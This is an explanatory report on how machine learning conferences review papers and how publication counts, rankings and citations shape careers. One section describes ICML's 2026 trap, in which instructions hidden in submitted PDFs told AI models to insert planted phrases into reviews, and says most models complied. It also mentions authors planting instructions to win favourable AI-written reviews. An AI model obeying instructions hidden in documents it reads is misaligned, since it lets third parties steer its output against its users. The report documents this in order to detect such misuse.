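# Publication norms and career incentives in machine learning research

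## How machine learning research is published and rewarded

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science concerned with programs that learn tasks from data, publish most of their important work at conferences. The three most influential are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each meets once a year and publishes only papers that have passed review by other researchers. Universities, companies and funders consider a researcher's accepted papers when deciding whom to hire, promote or support.

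A publication norm is a shared expectation about what researchers disclose, withhold or make freely available when they publish. Machine learning researchers follow some norms almost without thinking, such as putting a free copy of a paper online. Other norms, such as checking whether a new method could be misused before releasing it, depend largely on the author's goodwill. Much of this difference depends on how much a norm burdens the person who follows it and whether anyone with power over that person's career insists on it. Both factors depend on how papers get published.

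### The route of a paper

Many papers first appear as preprints, which authors post publicly before or without peer review (assessment by other experts in the field), usually on the free online repository arXiv. Posting a preprint takes little effort and secures priority, the credit for being the first to publish a result. The organisers of NeurIPS acknowledge this motive in their 2026 handbook, where they permit preprints under the authors' names partly to give authors "the date-stamp of a public preprint". They also treat preprints and published papers alike when they judge whether a submission is new. For the 2026 conference, reviewers could not normally hold a paper that had appeared online after 1 March against a submission, but older papers counted as prior work. A submission could therefore lose its claim to originality because of a rival's February preprint, even if no reviewer had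 checked the rival's results.

Authors then submit the paper by the conference deadline, which NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* set at 6 May for full papers. They upload a single file with at most nine pages of main text, followed by references, appendices and a checklist of questions on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. They remove their names because review is double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers are not told each other's identities. Reviewers could often find the named preprint with a quick search, but the organisers forbid this. A paper that reveals its authors or runs well over the page limit may be desk rejected, which means the organisers turn it away without judging its scientific merit. Authors may not send the same paper to another conference or journal while it is under review, so several months of work depend on one decision.

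The conference then assigns the paper to several reviewers and to an area chair, a more experienced researcher who supervises the reviewing of a batch of papers and recommends which to accept. All of them are volunteers. Mao (2026), in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*, described receiving 16 papers, more than at any conference he had served before, and having to fit the work into his working days and weekends. Reviewers for NeurIPS 2026 had about four weeks. They scored each paper from 1 to 4 on quality, clarity, significance and originality, gave it an overall score from 1 to 6, and stated how confident they were. For an ordinary paper, the NeurIPS guidelines define quality as whether the work is technically sound and its claims well supported, and clarity as whether an expert could follow and ideally reproduce it. Significance depends on whether other people are likely to use the ideas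 or build on them, and originality on whether the paper offers new insight.

According to the timetable that NeurIPS published for 2026, authors received their reviews on 22 July and had five days to write a first response. The reviews included a new short note from the area chair on which objections would decide the outcome. Authors could answer each review in up to 10,000 characters but could not submit a revised paper. Reviewers, authors and the area chair then had a week to discuss the paper, after which the reviewers and area chair continued without the authors. ICLR lets authors upload revised versions during a public discussion.

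The area chair writes a meta-review that weighs the reviews and the authors' response and explains the recommendation. A senior area chair checks it, and the programme chairs, who run the whole selection, make the final decision. In practice the area chair has the most influence. The NeurIPS organisers wrote in *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) that the area chair's judgement "largely determines our program". An area chair may even overrule unanimous reviewers if the justification is as thorough as a full review.

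When a paper is accepted, its authors prepare a final version with one extra page, a statement of funding and competing interests, and a summary for the general public. At NeurIPS, at least one author must also register to attend in person, and the organisers can revoke the acceptance if nobody presents the work. When a paper is rejected, its authors usually revise it and submit it to the next conference. In 2026 the full-paper deadlines were 28 January for ICML, 6 May for NeurIPS and 25 September for ICLR, so the next deadline was never more than about five months away.

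After a paper is published, other researchers may cite it in their own papers. Citations accumulate over years, and a hiring committee often cannot wait for them. ICLR's organisers wrote, in explaining their submission policies for 2027, that the value of research often becomes visible only with years of hindsight, and that acceptance gives institutions a provisional signal in the meantime. They listed help with allocating jobs, tenure, grants and computing power among the reasons for having peer review.

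### Why conferences and not journals

In most sciences, researchers can submit a paper to a journal at any time of year, and an editor may ask for several rounds of revision before accepting it. Conferences in those fields are for meeting people and hearing about unfinished work. In 2009 Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, wrote there that computing was, as far as he knew, the only scientific community that published mainly through conferences.

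The standard defence of conference publication is *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, which David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman drafted in 1999 for the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents computing departments and laboratories in North America. They argued that conference papers in experimental computing reached print in about seven months, compared with one to two years for journals. They added that each conference paper received four or five evaluations, compared with two or three at a journal, and that researchers could present their work to peers in person. They conceded that conferences imposed tight page limits and left little time to polish papers.

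Speed has since become a weak argument for publishing at conferences rather than in journals. Vardi pointed out that physicists share results quickly through preprints, and that the journal *Science* typically reached a decision within two months. *Science* is a favorable example for journals, but NeurIPS took twenty weeks from deadline to decision in 2026, and by then anyone interested could have read the preprint. The meeting itself isn't indispensable either. In 2026, ICML made attendance optional for authors and gave unpresented papers the same standing in its proceedings as presented ones.

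Lance Fortnow argued in *Communications of the ACM* in 2009 that the main role of computing conferences had become "rating papers and people", and that hiring committees looked first at the number and quality of the conferences on a candidate's list. He thought this was bad for the field because researchers submit when a deadline arrives rather than when the work is ready, and many do just enough to get accepted. His article was an opinion piece and included no measurements. Official advice now supports the reliance on conferences he described. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025), written on behalf of the CRA, tells universities that conference papers rank level with journal papers or above them. Under its *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*, Swarthmore College's computer science department attaches this document to every tenure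 candidate's file so that colleagues from other disciplines know how to read the publication list.

Machine learning has respected journals, including the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, which accept papers year-round. NeurIPS (2026) now invites some of these papers for presentation at the conference to make them more visible, which suggests that the conference reaches a larger audience than the journals do.

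### Three kinds of publication norm

Publication norms fall into three groups, based on what a researcher gives up by following them and who benefits.

Some norms help the author, and free access is the clearest case. Posting a preprint takes only an upload, and it gives the author readers, possible citations and a dated claim to the result. It also helps readers without a journal subscription, but the author would have reason to post the paper even without considering them.

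Other norms, such as reporting a safety evaluation, require effort from the author and mostly benefit someone else. A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system can cause or help cause harm, or whether its safeguards hold. It takes the author's time and computing power, and may add an awkward finding to an otherwise attractive paper. The benefit goes to companies that might build on the method and to members of the public who will never hear of it.

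Another norm is to withhold hazardous results, which are findings, methods, datasets or models whose publication could help someone cause serious harm. An author who withholds a result has no paper to submit or add to a publication list, and loses priority if somebody else publishes the same thing. Some precautions still allow publication. The code of ethics in the NeurIPS handbook advises authors to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. But the code of ethics also calls for every submission to include enough information to reproduce the results, and an author who leaves out the dangerous step may fall short of that.

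The grouping describes typical cases. A safety evaluation is far less of a burden for a company laboratory with its own testing team than for a student working alone. The consequences of ignoring a norm can also change suddenly if a body the researcher depends on decides to enforce it.

### The gatekeepers and what they can do

A gatekeeper is a body whose approval researchers need and that can make following a norm a condition of that approval. It can require something, check whether researchers have done it, reward those who have and penalise those who have not. A requirement alone is easy to announce and to evade.

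Conferences already enforce reviewing, a duty that takes authors' time and benefits others. ICML requires most submissions to name an author who will review for the conference. Area chairs see whether the reviews arrive and whether they are good. Under the rules ICML announced for 2026, a reviewer who neglects this duty may have all their own papers desk rejected, which also affects every co-author. NeurIPS doesn't let late reviewers see the reviews of their own papers until they submit the reviews they owe, or until two days before the response period ends.

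Conferences are more lenient about the social consequences of research. ICML requires a statement on them but supplies a stock sentence that authors may copy, and ICLR only recommends an ethics statement. NeurIPS tells reviewers that a "no" on the checklist is typically not a reason to reject a paper. Reviewers at NeurIPS and ICML can refer a worrying paper to ethics reviewers, who comment on it but cannot reject it. The programme chairs can reject it in extreme cases. Conferences have enforced their rules most strictly when their own operation was at stake.

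Journals have much the same powers as conferences but no fixed deadline, so their editors can more easily ask for a missing test and wait for the results.

Funders can attach conditions to a grant and refuse further funding to a researcher who ignores them. Employers decide on hiring and promotion, and a company can also block a paper's publication. Both could require a safety evaluation, but they rely heavily on conference reviewers' judgement when they assess a researcher. If reviewers do not ask for a safety evaluation, a hiring committee that counts accepted papers will not notice that it is missing.

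Professional societies work mostly through other institutions. Researchers don't need the Computing Research Association's approval to publish, but its advice reaches tenure committees. The Association for Computing Machinery and the IEEE Computer Society sponsor many of the leading computing conferences. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing service of the Association for Computational Linguistics, expects authors to complete a responsible research checklist and discuss how their work might affect society.

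### One month before a deadline

Suppose that on 6 April 2026 a doctoral student has a working method for adapting a freely downloadable language model to new tasks at very low cost. She suspects that the method could also undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. To find out, she would have to collect such requests, adapt several models and compare how often they refuse before and after. That would take a month, which is all the time she has before the NeurIPS deadline. She could instead spend the month comparing her method with its closest rival. NeurIPS gives a missing comparison of this kind as an example of an objection that can decide whether a paper is accepted.

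None of the four scores on the review form depends on whether a researcher ran a misuse test. A test might still help her a little, because the organisers ask reviewers to reward authors who are open about limitations and possible harm. But a paragraph on possible misuse also counts as openness, and she can write one in an afternoon.

She could do both jobs and submit to ICLR in September. ICLR announces its decisions on 16 December, twelve weeks after NeurIPS, so her autumn applications would have to describe the paper as under review. Another group might publish a similar method in the meantime. A preprint would protect her priority, but it would also circulate the method before anyone had tested it. Alternatively, she could submit in May and run the test over the summer. NeurIPS allows new results in an author's response, although acceptance depends on the original submission, and the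 final version can have an extra page. If she runs the test at all, this is probably the best way to do it for her career, provided she still has the time and the will after the deadline.

If she runs the test and the models still refuse, she can add a reassuring paragraph to her paper. But if the method reliably removes their safeguards, the result is hazardous, and she must consider holding back a paper that her first job may depend on. Skipping the test lets her avoid that choice, and probably no one will raise it with her before publication unless a reviewer flags the paper for ethics review.

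## How conference acceptance selects papers

The three leading machine learning conferences each accept about a quarter of the papers they receive, and that share has held steady while submissions have risen sharply. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* reports that submissions to its main track, which is for ordinary research papers, grew from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. ICML submissions doubled in a year. The *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* from Paper Copilot, an independent site that tracks conference statistics, lists 12,107 for 2025, and ICML (2026) counted 24,661 for 2026.

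| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |

A conference's acceptance rate is the share of submitted papers it accepts, so it depends on which papers count as submitted. ICLR 2026 accepted 39% of the 13,763 papers on which it made a decision. Authors withdrew another 5,042 papers, many of them presumably after discouraging reviews, and including these lowers the rate to between 28% and 29%. The lower rate is a better estimate of an author's chances before submitting.

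A likely reason the acceptance rate stays near a quarter is that reviewers judge each paper against the others they see, so their standard shifts with the submissions. Lack of room does not explain the rate, since the NeurIPS chairs reported that in 2025 they accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold. The conference also tells its reviewers that they need not match any target.

Submissions have also outgrown the supply of experienced reviewers and area chairs. For 2025, NeurIPS recruited 20,518 reviewers and 1,663 area chairs. Each area chair had about 13 papers, and many were new to the job. The programme chairs acknowledged that this made decisions noisier. Where reviewers disagreed with each other or with the area chair, the programme chairs looked for agreement between the area chair and the senior area chair. The conference accepted some papers against the reviewers'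 wishes, and rejected others with high scores because an area chair had found a serious flaw late in the process. When some authors asked why they could not answer those late objections, the programme chairs replied that giving everyone a fair chance to respond would add weeks to the timetable. They also noticed reviewers raising their scores only to end an argument with the authors, then staying silent or critical in the private discussion.

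### Two committees, one paper

Reviewing does not measure quality precisely, since two committees given the same submissions accept different papers. NeurIPS has tested this twice. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 submissions, about a tenth of the total, to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues described a larger repeat from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023). The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and again about half of the accepted list would have changed with a different committee.

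A 23% disagreement rate between two NeurIPS committees means that nearly half of each committee's acceptances depended on who reviewed the paper. Suppose each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 24. Then 12 papers got in only with the first committee and 12 only with the second, which is nearly half of each committee's 25 acceptances. This is still more consistent than a lottery, since two random draws of 25 papers would disagree on about 38, and the second would leave out about 19 of the first 25.

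In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence revisited the 2014 papers and estimated that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective. They traced the rejected papers to where they were eventually published and found that higher scores went with more citations among these papers, but not among the accepted ones. They concluded that the committees had identified poor papers well but had been bad at identifying good ones. Citations are a rough measure of a paper's worth, and accepted papers have fairly similar scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Still, the result fits Beygelzimer and colleagues' finding that accepting fewer papers would make the outcome more arbitrary, because committees would be choosing among the papers on which reviewers agree least.

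Part of the disagreement is unavoidable because reviewers must judge whether a finding is new and important, which ICLR's organisers call entirely subjective. The organisers separate this from whether convincing evidence supports the paper's claims, which is mostly objective but can take a huge amount of work to check. Both experiments took place before most of the recent growth, so committees may well disagree more today.

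### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a paper has a 25% chance of acceptance at each conference and every decision is independent. The chance that three conferences all reject it is 0.75³, or 42%, so three attempts give it a 58% chance of acceptance. Submitting two such papers to a single conference gives a 1 − 0.75², or 44%, chance of at least one acceptance.

These figures favour authors who write more papers. Suppose a student has time for either one thorough paper or two ordinary ones. The two ordinary papers would bring her half an acceptance on average. If she wants a longer publication list, the thorough paper needs a 50% chance of acceptance to be equally worthwhile. If she needs only one acceptance, it needs a 44% chance. Doubling the work on a paper is therefore worthwhile only if it doubles or nearly doubles the chance of acceptance, and the consistency experiments suggest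 that much of the result is outside her control.

Conference deadlines also favour authors who work quickly. An author who finishes a paper in time for an earlier deadline can submit it one more time before job applications are due. If each submission independently has a 25% chance of acceptance, going from two attempts to three raises her chance of getting the paper accepted from 44% to 58%. She can lose that extra attempt by spending a month on an experiment that no reviewer will ask for.

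Conference organisers know about these incentives. ICML wrote in 2026 that noisy scores can encourage authors to submit more borderline papers, hoping the variation works in their favour. NeurIPS bans "thin slicing", which it describes as submitting two or more very similar papers in the hope that one gets in. It may reject both if publishing one would leave the other with too little to add.

The independence assumption overstates a paper's chances, though. A rejected paper goes to its next conference with the same weaknesses unless the author fixes them, and the first rejection is evidence that those weaknesses exist. Suppose, in a simple model, that half of all submissions have no chance and the other half each have a 50% chance at every conference. Each conference then accepts 25% of papers, two of its committees disagree on 25%, and half of the accepted list changes on a second run, which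 is close to what NeurIPS found. A randomly chosen paper has only a 44% chance of being accepted within three attempts. Its chance at the next conference drops to 17% after one rejection and 10% after two.

Authors' chances vary widely around the average. A paper in the better half has an 88% chance of being accepted somewhere within three attempts, so anyone who writes competent papers benefits greatly from resubmitting. Resubmitting a hopeless paper gains nothing, but its author seldom knows that it is hopeless, and a 10% chance may still be worth the few days it takes to reformat the file.

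A paper's chance of acceptance can change between submissions. Authors can use the reviews to improve it, though they do not always have time. In 2026, ICLR's deadline fell within days of the NeurIPS decisions. The paper also becomes less novel as rivals publish similar work. Chances vary between groups of authors too. ICLR found that about 20% of submissions to its 2026 conference had no author qualified to review for it. The organisers desk rejected a quarter of these papers and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the programme committee. Two papers by the same author also tend to have similar chances, since they usually share a supervisor, a writing style and a topic that may be in or out of fashion.

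### What reviewers reward

A noisy process can still push authors in a particular direction if reviewers consistently prefer one kind of paper. In *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) looked for such a preference in the two conferences' separate tracks for position papers, which argue for a view about the field rather than mainly report new results. They used an AI model to sort 191 of these papers, 95 from NeurIPS and 96 from ICML, by their main claim. About 75% proposed adjusting an existing practice, typically a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) or an evaluation method. Only 17% argued that the field should take up a new direction.

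The study also scored each paper from 0 to 5 on how closely its argument was tied to something concrete, such as a measurement, dataset or proposed experiment. These scores had almost no correlation with reviewers' ratings (0.04). Ratings also differed little by the kind of claim a paper made. On a ten-point scale, papers calling for a new direction averaged 6.29 and papers proposing an adjustment averaged 6.24.

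Yang and colleagues suggest that authors avoid ambitious proposals because a criticism of a benchmark is easier to check and to defend in a written review. They add that hiring committees may dismiss a proposal for a new direction as speculation. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them, and its ratings show no penalty for ambition. If reviewers are the cause, it is probably because of how authors expect them to respond. The evidence has other weaknesses. The study may have missed the papers that reviewers treated worst, because rejected papers that their authors had withdrawn were not public. A human annotator who could not see the AI model's labels agreed with 81% of them. Position papers are also a small part of each conference, and reviewers may judge ordinary research papers differently.

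For those papers, NeurIPS has tried to change what reviewers look for. Authors submitting in 2026 had to choose one of five contribution types, and NeurIPS gave reviewers extra guidance on applying the usual criteria to each. "Theory" is for papers that mainly contribute analysis and proofs. "Use-Inspired" is for work whose value lies in a real application. "Concept & Feasibility" covers risky ideas with only preliminary results, and "Negative Results" covers papers that explain why something failed. Everything else goes under "General", where the organisers expected most papers to fall.

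The label helps authors whose work would look weak by the usual criteria. A reviewer who expects a new method to outperform existing ones could easily reject a paper on a method that does not work, but the label "Negative Results" removes that reason for rejection. However, the organisers warn that they expect the standard for negative results and early-stage concepts to be high, a warning they do not give for the other types. A student with a failed experiment may reasonably conclude that it is still safer to write a paper reporting a modest improvement on a standard benchmark.

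### Rejection as a penalty

ICML threatens to desk reject papers by negligent reviewers, and its *Peer-review Ethics* counts breaking the rules on AI use as neglect. In 2026 the organisers desk rejected hundreds of papers under this policy.

The dispute was over large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots, which can produce a plausible review of a paper. The organisers had surveyed researchers in November 2025 and adopted two policies because opinion was divided. Under ICML's *LLM Policy*, Policy A prohibited reviewers from using LLMs at any stage, while Policy B let them use LLMs to understand a paper and polish a review. Reviewers stated which policy they would work under, and nobody who strongly preferred Policy B had to work under Policy A. Authors could insist on Policy A for their own papers if they were willing to follow it as reviewers.

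The organisers then set a trap, later described in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). They compiled 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each submission, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any AI model to include both phrases in its review. A person reading the paper would not see the instruction, so a reviewer who gave the file to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form would submit both phrases without noticing. The chance of drawing any particular pair was below one in ten billion. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

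The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed to Policy A. Of these reviewers, 398 were designated to review on behalf of their own submissions, and ICML desk rejected those 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 had no such submission, so they avoided that penalty. The organisers deleted every offending review and removed 51 reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. Area chairs then had to find replacements at short notice.

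Agarwal and colleagues put the probability of even one false match among all the Policy A reviews at 0.0001, which they could calculate because the phrases were random. To avoid accusing an innocent reviewer, they also had a person inspect every flagged review, in case the reviewer had spotted the hidden text and was reporting it. ICML did not use ordinary AI detectors, which estimate whether prose sounds machine-written.

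A flagged review might also have been sound. The organisers said they were judging only the breach of a promise, not the quality of the reviews or anyone's intentions. That answer is reasonable for a reviewer who chose Policy A, but less satisfying for co-authors who lost a submission because of someone else's review.

The use of hidden instructions is open to objection. NeurIPS prohibits authors from planting instructions for AI models in their papers, because an author could use them to obtain a favourable review. ICML altered authors' files in much the same way to catch reviewers who copied from chatbots. It marked every submission, including papers whose reviewers were free to use AI tools, though it punished only people working under Policy A. The method is also easy to evade. The organisers acknowledged that it was publicly known for almost the entire review period and may have caught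 only the most careless copying. The 1% is therefore a minimum, and reviewers who reworded a chatbot's answer probably escaped.

ICLR did use AI detectors in 2026, but more cautiously. The organisers ran two of them on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both had marked as entirely machine-written. Detectors are far from perfect, and ICLR did not want to punish reviewers who had used AI to tidy the wording of a sensible judgement. Area chairs therefore treated the warning as one sign of a poor review among others, and the conference planned to drop reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor ones. This approach needs more human judgement than ICML's, but it addresses authors' main concern, whether someone competent has read their paper.

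ICLR was stricter with authors, and announced that it would desk reject papers that relied extensively on AI models without disclosing it. In practice the organisers concentrated on references to publications that do not exist, an error that language models sometimes make and that is fairly easy to prove. Software extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. It produced many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated the title of a foreign paper into English, so area chairs checked the flagged references and programme chairs then checked them all again. At least three people looked at each suspect paper. ICLR desk rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal. It desk rejected 779 papers, or 4% of submissions, for procedural and content violations of all kinds, and attributed the unusually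 high figure partly to invented references. NeurIPS (2026) set a broader rule for its position papers, which authors had to write substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes.

Conferences seem to punish misconduct most when it is easy to check. It takes little expertise to check whether a review contains a planted phrase or whether a cited paper exists. Careless reviewing is probably more common than either offence, but proving it takes an experienced reader. In 2025, when NeurIPS introduced rejection as a penalty for grossly negligent reviewing, it confirmed 11 cases.

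### Changing the price of a submission

Reviewing papers takes volunteers a lot of time, but submitting one obliges authors to do little in return. Several recent reforms try to shift some of the work to authors. ICML required anyone who submitted four or more papers in 2026 to serve as a reviewer, area chair or other organiser, with some exceptions.

For its 2027 conference, ICLR limited each author to 20 submissions, of which at most one may have no author qualified to review for the conference. The 20-paper limit will affect very few people, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. The organisers said they could have defended a much lower number but did not want to hurt junior researchers whose supervisors expect to be co-authors on everything. The one-paper limit will have a wider effect, because about 40% of the 2026 papers with no author qualified to review, or some 8%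 of all submissions, came from people who had submitted several such papers. The limit would have excluded fewer than that, since each person could still have submitted one.

ICLR's organisers acknowledged that the one-paper limit may hurt experienced researchers from other fields, and junior researchers with a backlog of good papers that earlier reviewers had treated badly. It also gives newcomers a reason to offer co-authorship to someone qualified who did none of the work, and the organisers have asked people to report such arrangements. To further deter weak submissions, ICLR eventually publishes rejected papers with the authors' names, so submitting a weak paper puts their reputations at some risk. At NeurIPS, rejected papers stay private unless the authors choose to release them.

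Other reforms try to make decisions less random, which would give authors less reason to submit borderline papers. In 2026, ICML asked authors with several submissions to rank them by quality. If reviewers scored the paper an author ranked lowest far above the one she ranked highest, the organisers had reason to look at those reviews again. The method takes authors almost no effort, but it doesn't work for those with only one paper.

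NeurIPS concentrated on area chairs. For 2026, it aimed to give each of them papers from a single subject area and planned discussions before the submission deadline so they could agree on standards for their part of the field. It also extended its penalties for negligent reviewers to area chairs, who may now lose their own submissions if they write poor meta-reviews or fail to engage with their reviewers. More consistent area chairs would make the outcome of a second attempt depend less on chance. But none of these reforms stops an author from sending a rejected paper to the next conference, and resubmitting is still sensible for a student with one decent paper.

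## How citations and publication lists decide careers

How much that paper helps the student depends partly on where she studies. Doctoral candidates at the Technion in Israel need a first-author paper at a top-tier conference before they can defend their thesis, according to *Beyond Journals*, a study by Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues (2026) of how Hungary assesses its computer scientists. The researchers knew of only three doctoral schools in Hungary whose regulations explicitly recognise good conference papers. Elsewhere in the country, a student might publish at NeurIPS and still need journal papers for her degree.

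### From a degree to a visa

Suppose she graduates and applies to be an assistant professor. She sends a publication list, a research plan and the names of people who will write letters for her. The committee has far more applicants than interviews to offer. Few of its members work on her topic, but they all know what a NeurIPS paper is. In *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem*, Shaw, Maher and Webster (2026) say that getting a good academic interview takes "10 good papers" and that industrial employers expect as much. Their paper is an opinion piece about software engineering, and they give no hiring data to support the figure.

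An American university usually decides about six years after hiring a researcher whether to give her tenure, a permanent post. The department asks senior researchers elsewhere to assess her work, and by then they can look at her citations as well as the conferences where she has published. Funders consult the same record. The US National Science Foundation lets applicants list up to ten publications or other products, five of them closely related to the proposal. Tapolcai and colleagues report that in Hungary, conference papers have counted heavily in some competitive grants even though the national system favours journals.

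Publications may also help a foreign researcher stay in the United States. One route to permanent residence, for people of "extraordinary ability", normally requires evidence on at least three of ten criteria. Scholarly articles can satisfy one criterion, and reviewing other people's papers can satisfy another. Citations can support a claim to have made an original contribution of major significance.

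Companies recruit at conferences. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, sponsored the NeurIPS meeting in San Diego and had a recruiting booth there, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Shaw and colleagues point out that researchers often get money to attend a conference only if they are presenting a paper, so an acceptance may also pay for a student's trip to meet employers. Students have little besides publications to show those employers, while people already at a company can build a career on unpublished work.

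She will use the same paper at each of these steps. If a conference accepts it in the third year of her doctorate, it can support all her later applications, but if acceptance comes two years later, it may be too late for the most important ones.

### Lists and scores

Committees that cannot judge a conference themselves can look up its rank. The China Computer Federation (CCF), the main professional society for computing in China, sorts conferences and journals into ranks A, B and C. Many Chinese universities write these ranks into their rules for graduation and promotion. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, a page on the CCF's recommended conferences in software engineering and AI, lists both NeurIPS and ICML in Rank A. An association of computing departments in Australasia maintains the CORE ranking, the usual international standard, which runs from A* down to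 C. Tapolcai and colleagues estimate that A* conferences publish about 6% of computing conference papers and A conferences another 11%.

They also turn the ranking into a score for each researcher. A paper counts as 1 at an A* conference, a third at an A conference, a sixth at B, a ninth at C and a fifteenth at an unranked conference. Someone with two A* papers and three A papers therefore scores 3, which in their experience can give a strong chance of a research post abroad. A score of 12 is competitive even at leading universities. The weight of a third is based on rarity. Papers at A or above make up 17% of the total, nearly three times the share at A*, so they assume that reaching A* takes about three times as much "creative energy". That is a large assumption, because chance has so much influence on acceptance.

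CSRankings, a website created by Emery Berger of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, ranks departments by the papers their current faculty have published at a short list of selective conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. It divides the credit for each paper equally among its authors. Suppose a professor publishes four papers, each with four students. She earns her department one-fifth of the credit for each paper, or 0.8 in total. CSRankings doesn't count the students' shares because students are not faculty. If a colleague in the same department replaced one student on each paper, the department would earn 1.6.

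To combine several areas of computing, the site adds one to a department's count in each area and takes the geometric mean, which favours breadth. With two areas, a department with counts of 15 and 0 scores √(16 × 1), or 4, while one with counts of 8 and 7 scores √(9 × 8), or about 8.5. A professor's past papers move with her when she changes university, so a department can rise by hiring someone with a long publication list. Dividing a paper's credit among its authors discourages adding people from other universities who did little work. But two modest papers still count for twice as much as one thorough paper with the same number of authors. A safety evaluation adds nothing to the department's score unless it helps to get a paper accepted.

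Citations matter more as a career goes on. The best-known summary of them is the h-index, which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed in 2005. A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which h of her papers have at least h citations each. Suppose she has six papers with 120, 40, 9, 5, 4 and 1 citations. Her h-index is 4, not 5, because only four of the papers have at least five citations. More citations to the first paper would not change it, but one more to the fifth would raise it to 5.

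The h-index can never exceed the number of papers, so someone whose only paper is famous scores 1. It also counts every citation equally, whatever the reason for it. If a researcher releases a model with a dangerous flaw, a paper that exploits the flaw adds as much to her citation count as a paper that repairs it.

### What committees reward

For *How Significant Are the Public Dimensions of Faculty Work in Review, Promotion and Tenure Documents?* (2019), Juan Pablo Alperin, Erin McKiernan and colleagues studied such documents from 129 universities in the United States and Canada. They found that traditional publications and citation measures featured prominently. Only about 5% of the universities explicitly mentioned open access, often with a note of caution.

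McKiernan, Alperin and colleagues then searched the same collection for mentions of the journal impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. In *Use of the Journal Impact Factor in Academic Review, Promotion, and Tenure Evaluations* (2019), they found it or a closely related term in documents from 40% of research-intensive universities and 18% of those that mainly award master's degrees. Of the universities that mentioned it, 87% supported its use in at least one document.

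Danielle Rice and colleagues found a similar pattern in biomedicine in *Academic Criteria for Promotion and Tenure in Biomedical Sciences Faculties* (2020), which examined guidelines from 92 universities around the world. Of these universities, 95% mentioned peer-reviewed publications, 28% mentioned the impact factor and 26% mentioned citations. One mentioned data sharing, and none mentioned publishing in open access outlets or registering studies in advance.

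These findings may not apply to machine learning. The impact factor applies to journals, and most machine learning papers are free to read whether or not promotion rules require it. A department might also value shared code without writing that down, and the documents do not record how committee members vote.

More direct evidence exists for computer science as a whole. Samuel Way, Daniel Larremore and Aaron Clauset modelled the hiring of 2,659 tenure-track faculty across 205 North American departments in *Gender, Productivity, and Prestige in Computer Science Faculty Hiring Networks* (2016). In their model, hiring depended most directly on how much candidates had published and on the prestige of the university they came from relative to the one that hired them. The study predates most of the growth in machine learning. It also covers only people who were hired, so it cannot show how their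 publication counts differed from those of unsuccessful applicants.

In a rougher comparison by Tapolcai and colleagues, 43 of the 56 researchers with a score of at least 12 now work abroad, compared with 49 of the 228 with a score of at least 1 but below 3. Foreign employers may be rewarding conference papers, but moving abroad could also raise a researcher's output, because researchers who join a university that encourages and pays for conference work will probably publish more of it. Tapolcai and colleagues did count many more A* papers by the same authors once they included those written at foreign institutions.

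There is even less evidence on company hiring. Advertisements for research posts often list papers at leading conferences as a preferred qualification, but they don't show what decided who was hired. There appears to be no published comparison of successful and unsuccessful applicants for machine learning posts at universities or companies.

### Where authors take their work

Where researchers choose to publish gives some indication of what they expect employers to value. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language, have traditionally published at conferences linked to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), but the general machine learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR accept much of the same work. In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) followed 4,181 established NLP authors and found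 that the average share of their papers at general machine learning venues rose by 8.6 percentage points between 2015–2020 and 2021–2026.

New researchers also shifted toward general machine learning venues. Jurgens looked at the first three papers on language that each new researcher published as first author. The share who published most of these papers at general machine learning venues rose from 5% among those who started in 2019 to 21% among those who started in 2024. The trend remained when he controlled for where students' supervisors had published.

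Citations may be one reason language researchers publish at machine learning venues. Jurgens matched each language paper at a machine learning venue with the three most similar papers from the same year at ACL venues, and the machine learning papers had about 75% more citations. When he compared papers by the same author, the gap grew to about 118%, so it is not simply due to better-known authors preferring NeurIPS. But Jurgens does not claim that the venue causes the extra citations. An author may well send her strongest paper to NeurIPS and a weaker one to an ACL conference, which would produce a gap even if the venue had no effect.

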